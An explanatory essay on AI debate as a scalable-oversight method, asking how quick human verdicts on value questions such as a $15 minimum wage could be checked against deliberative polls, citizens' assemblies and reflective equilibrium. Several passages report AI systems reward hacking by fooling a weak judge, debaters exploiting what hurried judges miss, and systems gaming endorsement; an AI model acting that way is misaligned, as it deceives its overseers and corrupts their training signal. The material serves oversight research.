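# Checking Quick AI Debate Verdicts Against Extended Deliberation

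## Why quick verdicts on value questions need checking

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, usually a person, decides between them. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that someone who could not work out an answer alone might still be able to tell which of two arguments holds up. The debates are short, and the judge often answers within minutes. When the question has a known answer, anyone can check this quick verdict against it. Questions about what people ought to do have no answer key, so a developer who relies on the verdict needs another way to check it. One option is to compare it with the answer people reach after extended deliberation, which means spending hours, weeks or months learning about the same question and thinking it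 over.

### How a debate produces a verdict

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the simplest version of the debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so each system does best by maximizing its chance of winning.

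Suppose two AI systems debate whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15. The first argues that it should, because millions of low-paid workers would earn more. The second argues that it shouldn't, because some employers in poorer regions would cut jobs. The first replies that the job losses would be small next to the gains, and the second that they would fall on the workers with the fewest alternatives. A judge then chooses between them. The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge had at most about 600 words to read, which takes around three minutes.

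Debates are deliberately short. A complete case for or against a higher minimum wage would be a huge tree of points, replies, and further replies, and a debate follows a single path through it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater proposes a vacation in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both debaters are strong, each has already picked the line of argument most likely to win, so the result on that one path is evidence about all the paths they left out. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the three researchers said experiments would have to test. But at the end of the minimum-wage debate, the debaters could both be telling the truth. The losses may well be small and also fall on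 the people with the fewest alternatives, and the judge still has to decide which of these counts for more.

A verdict can also serve as a training signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to play two roles, a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions. A weaker AI model judged each exchange eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If the solver won six of the eight, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training pushes the model towards whatever earns more reward. Human judges' time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

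A limited number of hurried human judgments could shape many later answers. Training also makes the judges' mistakes matter more than their number suggests. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their errors among the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. A debater rewarded for winning arguments about the minimum wage would likewise have an incentive to find whatever a judge with three minutes tends to miss.

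### The missing answer key

Part of the minimum-wage question is factual: how many workers would get a raise, how many would lose jobs or hours, how much prices would rise, and whether the effects in Mississippi would resemble those in Massachusetts. Economists disagree about some of these effects, but better data could bring them closer together. Other parts are about values: how many raises make up for one lost job, whether a loss to someone already poor should weigh more heavily, and whether Congress should set one wage floor for the whole country or leave the matter to the states. Two judges could accept the same forecasts and still pick different winners. In practice the two parts are hard to separate, since a phrase like "a living wage" involves both facts and values.

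Tests of debate have mostly used factual questions, because an experimenter has to know the right answers already to learn whether debate leads judges to them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, put this first on their list of requirements for a useful experiment. In their prototype, two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One told the truth about it, the other lied, and each could then reveal a single pixel. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and scored the judges before and after they read a debate. One pair concerned whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s was to restrict an existing market or the government was still doing exploratory research. The first is correct, so the experimenter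 can count it as an error when a judge picks the second.

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for the DeepMind study because a program can check the final answer. They kept the correct answers out of the main training runs and used them only to monitor training. When the model trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse, because it was learning to fool the judge. Someone watching only the reward would have thought the training was going well. Adding a critic held off this problem for much longer, but the researchers could establish that, too, only by checking answers. They list value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks that lack such answers and most need methods like debate.

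The most careful argument so far for relying on debate leaves out questions that involve value judgments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2025, outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It covers conceptual and empirical questions in AI research, where its authors expect people to have less systematic bias.

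Partial checks can catch certain faults in a quick verdict. Irving and Askell mention a field experiment in which researchers sent employers otherwise identical résumés under White-sounding and African American-sounding names. Nobody knows whether a given applicant deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference. An experimenter could run similar checks on the minimum-wage debate, for example by swapping the order of the speakers and seeing whether the verdict changes. But a judge could pass every such check and still have weighed jobs against wages in a way they would reject a week later.

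Alternatively, one could find people who judge well on questions with known answers and trust their judgment on value questions. This works only if the skill carries over, and being good at spotting false claims about supersonic aircraft seems like weak evidence of good judgment about fairness. Irving and Askell treat this as an open question. They note evidence that expertise often fails to transfer between fields, but think the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer better.

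### Values "corrected by reflection"

Even if no outside fact makes a verdict on the minimum wage right or wrong, a judge can still be mistaken under Irving and Askell's account of human values. By human values they mean roughly whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and with differences between groups taken into account. People answer badly when they are biased, when they lack knowledge, or when the problem is too big to think through in the time they have. In Irving and Askell's view, an AI system should aim for the answer a person would give if someone pointed out their biases, supplied all the relevant knowledge and allowed unlimited time. By that standard, a quick verdict is mistaken if the judge would abandon it under those conditions.

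Philosophers call the end state reflective equilibrium and have competing theories of it. Irving and Askell doubt that the idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy mix of processes, of which reasoning is only one. They also expect disagreement between individuals and between cultures to survive reflection. Even an ideal procedure might leave 60% of people in favour of the higher minimum wage and 40% against. A check on quick verdicts would then have to test whether they show a similar split, rather than whether they are correct.

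Debate could move a judge towards the reflective answer or away from it. Irving and Askell describe it as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias can reach better conclusions than they would alone, because the honest debater has a reason to expose it. If the judge instead enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, the debaters have a reason to confirm it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and does harm below it, but they did not know which side most people are on.

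"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" asks social scientists to study how to tell good judges from bad ones, and suggests comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of "people given more time to think", or of recognised experts. This was a brief suggestion about choosing judges, and using it to check debate itself on questions of value goes a step further. The paper also says that experimenters would need an independent source of truth, at least during testing, to know whether such a filter works. There is no such source for value questions like those about the minimum wage. Experimenters can confirm that extra time helps people on questions with known answers, but they must argue on other grounds that it helps with values too.

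### How often are the judges wrong?

The same difficulty came up in 2025, in a more mathematical form. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tried to design a debate that would still work when human judges make mistakes. In the formal versions of debate, the AI systems break a large question into many small ones, and people answer some of the small ones. Irving proposed assuming that people get at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of these wrong, without anyone knowing which. Written out, for a question x drawn from some distribution of questions μ, the assumption is

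Pr(the human answer to x is wrong) ≤ ε.

With ε at 0.05, people would give wrong answers to no more than 50 of 1,000 typical questions.

The protocol then has Alice argue that a statement is true and Bob attack it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. If Alice's case depends on a single human judgment, such as that no number of raises can excuse one lost job, Bob overwrites that judgment and wins. If her case has enough independent support to survive anything Bob can overwrite, she wins, and the conclusion holds even if people are wrong about some of the questions.

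Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about philosophical problems in AI safety, asked in the comments how anyone would choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that an experiment could verify, but Dai did not see how one could verify this assumption, since many of the questions have no ground truth to check people's answers against. Dai also worried that even a small ε might let Bob overwrite every judgment that bears on a given question, because those judgments are a tiny share of all possible ones. Dai offered this as an analogy from computability theory and was unsure how far it applied.

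Irving gave two answers. The first is that people can sometimes judge more accurately with more resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and more time. Comparing these judgments with ordinary ones helps estimate ε, provided one also knows μ. The second is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", and it is hardly a measurement, because it only finds how much error-proofing a developer can add before progress stops. Only the first approach helps estimate how often the judges are wrong, which is the basic case for using extended deliberation as a check.

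That answer has two weaknesses. First, as Irving noted in the post itself, trained debaters may steer people towards questions that are nothing like the ones they ordinarily face, and could learn to concentrate on the small fraction that people get wrong. A low error rate on everyday questions about wages would then be little reassurance. Second, "accurate" means different things for the two halves of the minimum-wage question. For the factual half it means correct, and a team of economists with six months will probably forecast job losses better than a layperson with three minutes. For the value half, a more accurate answer can only be one closer to what people would stand by on reflection, and it is disputed whether more time brings them closer to that.

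In the discussion under the UK AISI sketch, Dai argued that debate could push judges into unfamiliar territory, where people have to fall back on philosophical reasoning. Such reasoning is slow, and its conclusions depend on the path it takes, because people who accept a bad argument early on are hard to talk out of it later. Irving was more optimistic. Newton's physics is wrong but still works across a large range of problems, and Irving expected imperfect philosophical theories to be useful in the same way. Dai objected that people can see that such theories fail on some questions but cannot say exactly where they hold. Irving answered that the limits of Newton's theory began to show long before physicists had a replacement. Debaters might likewise be able to show when a question falls outside a theory's reliable range, so that the system could decline to answer it and remain useful elsewhere.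 Dai still thought that decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, was in a far more confusing state than Newton's physics had been.

Another participant in the thread divided the questions differently. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find. The commenter wrote that these can cause trouble for debate, but that the trouble should show up sooner on technical topics than in philosophy. Other questions, including ethical ones, have no such answer, and people have to deliberate about what they want. The commenter agreed that choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation could waste most of the value of the future, but considered this a separate problem from getting debate to work.

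Debate stays separate from moral deliberation as long as developers keep it away from value questions, as the UK AISI sketch does. Once a developer rewards a system for winning an argument about the minimum wage, the judge's three minutes of thought serve as the moral deliberation, even if nobody planned it. Dai's worry that conclusions depend on the path deliberation takes is harder to set aside, because it applies to slow thinking as much as to fast. A group that hears a persuasive but bad argument on the first morning of a weekend deliberation may spend the rest of the weekend building on it.

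### Reference standards

Medicine has long checked quick tests against slower, imperfect ones. A doctor who suspects strep throat can swab the patient's throat and run a rapid test that gives a result in minutes, or send a swab to a laboratory, which tries to grow the bacteria over a day or two. To evaluate the rapid test, researchers run both tests on the same patients and count how often the results agree. The laboratory culture is the reference standard, the best available measure against which to check a quicker one, but it can be wrong. Some children carry the bacteria harmlessly while a virus causes their sore throat, and the culture still comes back positive. Both tests can also make the same error. If a struggling child keeps the swabs away from the tonsils, both may come back negative even if the child has strep, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Statisticians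 can allow for these shared errors only if they know or assume something about how often they happen.

In the minimum-wage case, the quick verdict corresponds to the rapid test. The culture corresponds to people's deliberated opinion, the view they report privately after extended deliberation. The aim is to learn their reflective endorsement, the view they would hold and stand by after adequate information and careful thought, but nobody can observe that directly. Doctors, by contrast, can test for antibodies some weeks later to find out which patients really had the infection.

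Three forms of extended deliberation could supply the reference standard.

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, gives them balanced briefing materials, small-group discussions and a chance to question experts, then surveys them again. Participants don't have to agree, and the poll reports their final opinions and how much those opinions changed.

A citizens' assembly is a panel chosen by lottery that learns about an issue and discusses it over several weekends or months. It then votes on recommendations, so its main product is a collective position on, for instance, how high the minimum wage should be and how fast it should rise.

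In structured individual reflection, one person follows a set procedure to study and reconsider a question, without group discussion. For example, they might read the evidence on the minimum wage, write out the best case against their own view, and answer the question again a month later.

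## Deciding what the reference standard should represent

Before choosing one of these forms, a developer must decide what the deliberated opinion should represent. Suppose a judge reads a short AI debate on raising the minimum wage to $15 and sides with the increase. She then studies the question for a month and still favours it. A random sample of Americans also deliberates over a weekend, and 55% oppose it. Whether the judge's quick verdict passes the check depends on which of these results the developer cares about.

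The deliberated opinion could represent what an individual judge would endorse on reflection, what the whole population would think with good information and time to consider it, or the correct answer to the question, if it has one. The choice affects the design of the comparison. To learn what individual judges would endorse, researchers need to put the same people through both the debate and the longer deliberation. To learn what a population would think, they can give the two procedures to separate random samples and compare the percentages who give each answer. To learn the correct answer, they should recruit the people most likely to find it, who may not be a random sample.

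### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls described a method, reflective equilibrium, for arriving at moral views worth standing by. It is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. It starts from considered judgments, which are moral judgments a person makes when reasonably well informed, calm enough to think, and free of any personal stake in the answer. A judge who has just spent three minutes reading two AI systems' attempts to win an argument may not meet these conditions, so a quick verdict might not qualify even as a starting point.

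The person then looks for general principles that would explain their judgments, and adjusts both until they reach equilibrium, where the principles and judgments agree. Say someone thinks the minimum wage should go up, and decides that the principle behind this view is that the law should do whatever most helps the poorest workers. They then learn that a $15 minimum would put some of the poorest workers out of work. They can drop the principle, change their mind about the wage, or look for a better principle, perhaps one that values fair pay for its own sake.

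In a narrow reflective equilibrium, people only smooth out inconsistencies in the views they started with. Rawls preferred a wide one, in which they consider every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and anything relevant from economics, psychology and other fields, though he doubted that anyone could finish. A month of study would cover a small part of this, and participants in most deliberative exercises consider policies and never get to principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a looser version, in which a person's judgments, from the most particular to the most general, only have to agree with one another. That seems closer to what someone deliberating about wages could manage.

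Critics object that one person could reach several equilibria. Rawls conceded that the judgments people start from, and even the course their reflection takes, might affect where they end up. Defenders answer that the method can justify a belief without singling out one answer, and that two conflicting views may be equally justified. This is awkward for a reference standard, because if the judge could have ended her month of study on either side, it is partly luck whether her deliberated opinion matches her quick verdict. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests finding the point where two people's reflections diverged and asking who made the better decision there. Researchers could borrow this idea by having participants note when and why they changed their minds.

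Reflection may also leave biases in place. The encyclopedia cites a study in which the order and wording of moral questions swayed professional philosophers, and neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. Defenders reply that people can learn about such biases and correct for them, but the study gives some reason to doubt that they will do so without help.

### The fully informed self

Other philosophers hold "full-information" accounts, on which what is good for someone is what a version of them who knew everything relevant would want for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a person who has no desire to eat pineapple but would love the taste. Their informed desires seem a better guide to what is good for them than their current ones.

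Richard Brandt proposed that people repeatedly and vividly confront their desires with the relevant facts, and see which desires survive. Peter Railton instead asked what the informed self would want the actual, less informed self to want. The difference matters because someone who knows everything has no use for a library card, but would still advise an ordinary person to get one. Michael Smith similarly held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and he expected fully rational people to agree with one another.

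In the minimum-wage case, the adviser would know what it is like to raise a child on $7.25 an hour and what it is like to close a family restaurant. Connie Rosati doubted that one adviser could fully appreciate very different lives. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, illustrates the difficulty with ice cream. Someone who tries licorice and then peach can compare them because their tastes stay the same. But appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different kind of person than appreciating a life of stubborn insensitivity. An adviser who could appreciate both would have no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Rosati also argued that people may not care what the adviser wants. For example, the adviser needs empathy to grasp how much it hurts friends to hear about their faults, but a person without empathy may see no reason to listen to that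 adviser.

Sobel had raised a similar doubt about whether one viewpoint could take in every life a person might lead, though he later defended the informed-desire approach on other grounds. David Velleman made a different objection to Brandt, that the same facts can be presented in many forms and the form may change what a person wants. A table of forecast job losses and an interview with a laid-off cook could convey much the same fact but sway a judge by very different amounts.

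Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown the adviser to be impossible, and that a theory can require less. The adviser could know everything the person is capable of knowing, which Norlin thinks Rosati might accept. Extended deliberation could never supply more than this. But the weaker standard doesn't solve Velleman's problem, because somebody still has to choose between the table and the interview.

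Somebody also has to choose the rest of the procedure: what people read first, whether they talk to others, how long they take, and whether a strong intuition can outweigh a simple principle. A judge who reads a hotel cleaner's memoir in the first week and a restaurant owner's in the third might reach a different conclusion if she swapped them. She could pick the procedure she trusts most, but she may be torn between procedures too. Leaving the choice to her idealized self is circular, since researchers need a procedure to find out what her idealized self thinks.

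Most sensible procedures may reach the same answer, or at least rule out the same ones. Researchers can partly test this by running more than one procedure. If judges who study alone and judges who discuss the question in groups both reject a $30 minimum but split over $15, deliberation provides a usable standard for $30 and a much weaker one for $15.

### Is there a correct answer to track?

In a 2005 paper, the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things valuable should prefer informed desires to actual ones. Sobel recounts Enoch's comparison with a watch, whose battery people replace because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, nobody would have a reason to replace the battery. Enoch concluded that improving people's desires makes sense if there are independent facts about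 value for the improved desires to track, but the full-information theorists wanted to do without such facts.

Enoch also considered the defence that informed desires simply give more plausible results, but he thought a theory needs more justification than that. Another defence is that people already try to imagine their options more fully when they are unsure what to do. Enoch explained this by saying that people implicitly believe in independent values and are trying to find them. He conceded that the theorists have a stronger position if they present their account as a revision of ordinary thinking about value.

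Sobel's own defence is that people should know what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would vary the order of the flavours, have the person cleanse their palate between them, and make sure they were equally hungry each time. These precautions don't assume that any flavour is best independently of what the taster likes. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

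Sobel's defence supports much of the extended deliberation used to check quick verdicts, including telling people what a higher minimum wage would do, letting them hear from those it would affect, and varying the order of the speakers. It offers less support for other common features, such as discussion in mixed groups or pressure to be consistent. Those features need some other justification, such as fairness or evidence that they help people understand the options.

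Some philosophers do think that moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's desires. On their view, a deliberating group is an instrument like the watch, and a random sample of citizens is probably not the best one. The political philosopher Lafont (2017) points out in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that organizers who wanted only the best answers could invite foreigners or experts, or exclude anyone likely to be biased, as courts do with jurors. For the minimum wage, this might mean excluding restaurant owners and minimum-wage workers. Developers would still have no known correct answers to check the group's answers against, whoever took part.

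### What an informed public would think

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, claims that if a random sample starts out with the same range of views as everyone else, its views after deliberation show what everyone else would think if they deliberated too. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), Fishkin and colleagues describe the aim as a picture of "what the entire public would think under good conditions". Researchers can check the starting point by comparing the sample with people who did not take part, but they cannot directly check that the same deliberation would have changed everyone else's views in the same way. Fishkin and colleagues also accept that the phrase "good conditions" needs continual questioning, both in theory and through experiments.

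Lafont largely accepts that a well-run poll reflects what the majority would think if informed, but she objects to giving such groups the power to decide. The 55% who came out against the higher minimum wage heard the same speakers and read the same material as the 45% who supported it. A citizen who favours the increase and did not take part cannot know which side she would have joined, so she has no reason to adopt the majority's view as her own. She could read the transcripts and make up her mind, but then she would be trusting her own judgment rather than the group's.

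Lafont also thinks the two attractions of these groups conflict. Organizers choose participants to mirror the public, then use information and discussion to filter out poorly considered opinions. The more this filtering changes participants' views, the less those views mirror the public's, and if it changes nothing, an ordinary poll would have done as well.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* offers three answers. First, the people who stayed at home belong to the population that the sample represents. Second, news coverage can pass on the participants' reasons, which should appeal somewhat to a public that resembles them. Third, organizers could bring far more people into the same kind of discussion, for instance by using software to moderate small groups online. The first answer is right about the population but doesn't address Lafont's concern about the individual citizen. The second would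 give her reasons to consider and the third a chance to deliberate herself, which is roughly what Lafont wants.

When researchers use a deliberative poll only to check AI debate, nobody has to obey the result, so much of the dispute no longer applies. But Lafont's point about individuals still affects how to read the figures. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour the increase after a quick debate, and 60 favour it after deliberating. If 20 people switched from yes to no and another 20 from no to yes, the quick debate would be a good guide to the population's view but a poor guide to individuals' views, because 40 people changed their verdict.

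Lafont's objection applies in full if a developer then trains an AI system to follow the deliberated majority, because the system would apply that majority's view to people who never deliberated. She suggests treating a gap between the views of a deliberating group and the wider public as a reason to re-examine the arguments, without automatically adopting the group's view. Developers could treat a gap between quick verdicts and deliberated opinions the same way.

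### Endorsement and legitimacy

A person can stand by a conclusion because good reasoning led to it, or because someone manipulated them skilfully. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, separates the two in *Legitimate Deliberation*, a proposal about what AI systems should aim for. In Demski's terms, Alice endorses Bob's opinion if she expects that she would adopt it on learning what it is. For a statement X, this means

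P<sub>Alice</sub>(X | P<sub>Bob</sub>(X) = p) = p.

If Alice endorses Bob's opinion, then learning that he puts the chance of large job losses at 70% moves her own estimate to 70%. People can endorse their own future opinions in the same way. A judge might well expect to trust whatever she thinks after a month of study. She would have less reason to trust what she thinks when drunk or exhausted, and people may be exhausted at the end of a long weekend of meetings.

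Endorsement is an attitude, and it can be mistaken. Demski expects that an AI system built to maximize endorsement would find loopholes in the rules of thumb people use to decide what to trust. Demski uses "legitimacy" to mean what people should look for when they endorse something, which is good reasoning itself. Demski suspects that no simple theory captures legitimacy, and lists dozens of possible signs of it. For example, the reasoning has no agenda behind it and treats rival hypotheses fairly, there is no equally good argument for the opposite conclusion, and the relevant people have had a chance to object. A commenter replied that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy too, which could lead to different conclusions. The commenter advised people to keep making choices that seem legitimate at each step and not to expect guarantees.

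The distinction applies to slow deliberation as well as to quick debates. A debater might persuade a judge with a moving but atypical story about one bankrupt café. If the story affects how she interprets everything she reads over the next month, she will still endorse the verdict at the end. Researchers therefore cannot rely on participants' satisfaction with their conclusions, and have to examine how participants reached them.

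### Would people accept the results?

Some AI researchers have proposed aligning AI systems to reflection procedures, so that a system would act on the conclusions of a procedure such as a long debate rather than on the moral views people hold today. In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States on what they thought of seven ways to settle social policy, including democracy, debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking for a long time. Respondents also imagined a future society in which everyone is much smarter than the smartest people today, is better educated than today's professors, and wants to find the best solution.

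Respondents supported the procedures more in the imagined society. Their support fell when they had to assume that a procedure had produced the opposite of their own view, and fell further when the disagreement was about abortion. Even then, the average response was favourable for every procedure except leaving the decision to friends and family, one of the seven.

This is mild evidence of public support, as Hobbhahn and Landgrebe say. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and the sample was not nationally representative. Most respondents also expected the procedures to produce results slightly closer to their own view, and those who expected this more strongly tended to like the procedures more. A hypothetical society of benevolent geniuses is also very different from real people deliberating for a weekend.

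The survey did not ask about AI. A later survey from the same project asked 1,000 Americans how to instruct a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker. Having the AI think through many possible outcomes and choose the best one for society did well in all three cases, and leaving the instructions to the AI's developer did badly. But neither survey showed people the result of an actual deliberation and asked whether they accepted it.

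### Conditions for a sound proxy

Any real deliberation will fall far short of full information or a wide reflective equilibrium. To serve as a proxy for what people would endorse on reflection, it should meet at least five conditions: participants have adequate information, they change their minds only in response to reasons, their new opinions are stable, independent runs give similar results, and people endorse the process itself. Researchers can measure stability and repeatability directly, but they can measure the other three only in part.

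Researchers can use quizzes to check whether participants learned anything. Participants deliberating about the minimum wage, for example, could answer questions before and after about its current level, who earns it, and the range of job losses economists forecast. A control group that answers the same questions at the same times without deliberating shows how much people would have learned from the news. But a quiz can't establish that the information was adequate, because someone has to decide which facts matter, and a participant may know every forecast and still have little idea what losing a job is like.

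Researchers can check whether reasons drove the changes by asking people about specific considerations as well as the policy. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* tests whether identifiable reasons help explain how opinions moved. If the people who turned against a higher minimum wage are mostly those who came to expect larger job losses, that is consistent with reasons having driven the change. If everyone at one table turned against it whatever they thought about jobs, the group's influence is a more likely explanation. This evidence is only partial, because people sometimes reach a conclusion first and adopt the reasons afterwards.

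Researchers can test whether opinions are stable mostly by asking the same people again later. In the climate deliberation that the same paper reports, 962 participants and a control group of 661 answered the survey at recruitment, at the end of the deliberation and about a year later. The control group is necessary because events between surveys can change everyone's opinions. But people may also keep an opinion because they are stubborn. More than 80% of Hobbhahn and Landgrebe's respondents thought it unlikely that they would change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years, and few of them can have been in reflective equilibrium. Stability therefore means little unless the participants also had good information and were open to argument.

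Testing repeatability requires large samples and a second run with new participants and facilitators, which is expensive. With 200 people in each run and opinion close to evenly split, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about ten percentage points, and more if people influence others in their small groups. Finding 55% against the minimum wage increase in one run and 48% in the next would therefore not show that anything had gone wrong, but 55% and 25% would. If both runs use the same misleading briefing, they may agree because they share its errors. An individual can't truly repeat the process, having already studied the question, so researchers can only compare different people who started with similar views.

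Surveys can also ask whether people endorse the process, but it matters when researchers ask and whom. Participants who like the outcome have a reason to approve of the process, and a manipulated group may approve most strongly. Researchers learn more by asking people before they know the result whether they would accept it if it went against them, as Hobbhahn and Landgrebe did with imaginary procedures. Researchers can then ask again among participants who ended up in the minority and outsiders on both sides who have read the transcripts. If supporters of a higher minimum wage still call the process fair after the result goes against them, their approval cannot come from liking the result.

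## Collecting the quick verdicts

After an AI debate, a judge can say who argued better or what should be done, and the answers can differ. In February 2019 IBM's Project Debater, an AI system that argues aloud, faced the champion debater Harish Natarajan before an audience in San Francisco. The system argued for preschool subsidies and Natarajan argued against them. Fortune (2019) reported that the audience gave Natarajan the win after 25 minutes. According to Synced (2019), support for his side had risen from 13% to 30%, which means about 70% of the audience still didn't back it. Synced also reported that almost 60% of the audience said the system had enriched their knowledge of the subject, compared with 20% for Natarajan.

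Reporters disagreed about the result. VentureBeat (2019) described a draw, in which 17% of the audience changed their minds in each direction. The rise from 13% to 30% is also 17 points, so VentureBeat may have counted one shift twice. Researchers can avoid this kind of confusion by deciding before the debate how to count the votes.

### Asking what should be done

Participants in a deliberative poll rate policies and never see the debaters, so their ratings can be compared only with a judge's answer about the policy. The wording of the question also has to match. Suppose participants rate the sentence "Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15" from 0 to 10, but judges choose between a debater who wants $15 and one who wants no change. A judge who would prefer $12 has to pick a side, while a participant with the same view can answer 5, so the two would appear to disagree.

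*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) avoided this problem by reusing 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated some of the proposals before and after talking to an AI system, so the changes in their ratings could be compared with those in the original polls. Participants chatted with a single system rather than judging a debate, but the same design would work for debates.

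If a developer plans to train AI systems on who wins, researchers should also ask judges to name the winner, preferably after they rate the proposal so that naming a winner doesn't influence the rating. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes a survey that measured opinions and persuasiveness separately. Its 391 participants gave their stance on topics such as universal basic income before and after reading three comments, and rated how convincing each comment was. If many judges of the minimum-wage debate name the first debater the winner but rate the proposal 3 out of 10, the training signal differs from the judges' own opinions even before any deliberation.

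*Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) used votes from a debating website whose audience scored debaters on six criteria, including who "made more convincing arguments". It excluded debates that ended in a tie or came down to one vote, so that the remaining debates had clear winners. Researchers checking quick verdicts should keep such close debates, because a population that is evenly split on the minimum wage may still be evenly split after deliberating.

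### Before and after, in both orders

Judges should give an opinion and a confidence rating both before and after they read the debate. Studies of AI persuasion commonly use before-and-after ratings, as the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes. Without the first answers, researchers can't tell a judge who already favoured $15 from one whom the debate persuaded. But answering beforehand may make people reluctant to change their answers, so researchers could have some judges skip that step and compare the final ratings.

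Opinions can shift for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Hewitt and colleagues assigned a quarter of participants to a control group that chatted with the AI system about travel. A study of debate could have its control group read a debate on an unrelated subject and then rate the minimum-wage proposal again.

The order of the debaters also matters. In a sequential debate, the second debater sees what the first has written and gets the last word. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI judge favoured the second debater in nearly every pairing of models tested. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's new statement, so researchers can show the same statements in either order. Half the judges should see each order. If 60% favour $15 when its supporter appears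 second and 48% when its supporter appears first, the average is 54%, and the 12-point gap measures the effect of order.

Researchers should fix the number of rounds and the word limit in advance and make them the same for both sides. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn, half the limit they had used with an AI judge, to hold people's attention. They also gave each person only one debate, so that one topic could not affect the answer to another. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, excluding some people for failing an attention check or finishing suspiciously fast. Researchers should write down such exclusion rules before they look at the verdicts.

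A single judge's verdict is weak evidence of what people in general think after a debate. With 100 judges and opinion evenly split, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and with 25 judges it is about 20. But if all 100 read the same transcript, one unusually good argument could sway the whole result. It would be better to generate ten debates on the minimum wage and give each to ten judges, with five reading one side first and five the other. The judges should answer separately, before they talk to one another.

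### Debates with a known answer

In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues ran five experiments in which people judged factual questions on ten scientific and technological topics. They compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly after hearing from the adviser. In three of the experiments, the judges who read a debate also took part in a vote or a discussion, or could be grouped afterwards.

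| Procedure | Correct at first | Correct after debate or advice | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

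Judges answered before and after each debate, and 20.7% switched from the wrong answer to the right one, while only 4.3% switched the other way. With the adviser, the figures were 20.0% and 22.5%, so people often changed their minds but were no more accurate overall. Their confidence also rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The comparison slightly favors debate, because its judges started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. About half of the difference in gains comes from the different starting points.

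The researchers assembled the voting groups afterwards, putting people who had read debates on the same question into 72 groups of three and calculating how each group would have voted. In the weighted version, judges who reported more confidence counted for more. With weighting, final accuracy was 65.3%, but the gain of 19.4 points was the same as with a simple majority. Judges' confidence was somewhat informative, since 61.3% of all the pooled judges were right, compared with 74.0% of those who reported confidence of 75 or higher. The minimum wage debate has no right answer to score verdicts against, but researchers could test whether the confident verdicts are the ones people keep after deliberating.

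In another experiment, two to four people who had read a debate discussed it for three to ten minutes in an online chat room with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy had risen during the debate and barely changed during the discussion. In mixed panels, where one person talked with two AI models that each argued for one of the two statements, the small improvements could easily have been due to chance. We can learn little about the reference standard from this experiment, because a few minutes of typed chat is very different from a weekend of deliberation. But it does suggest that researchers lose no accuracy by recording verdicts before any discussion starts.

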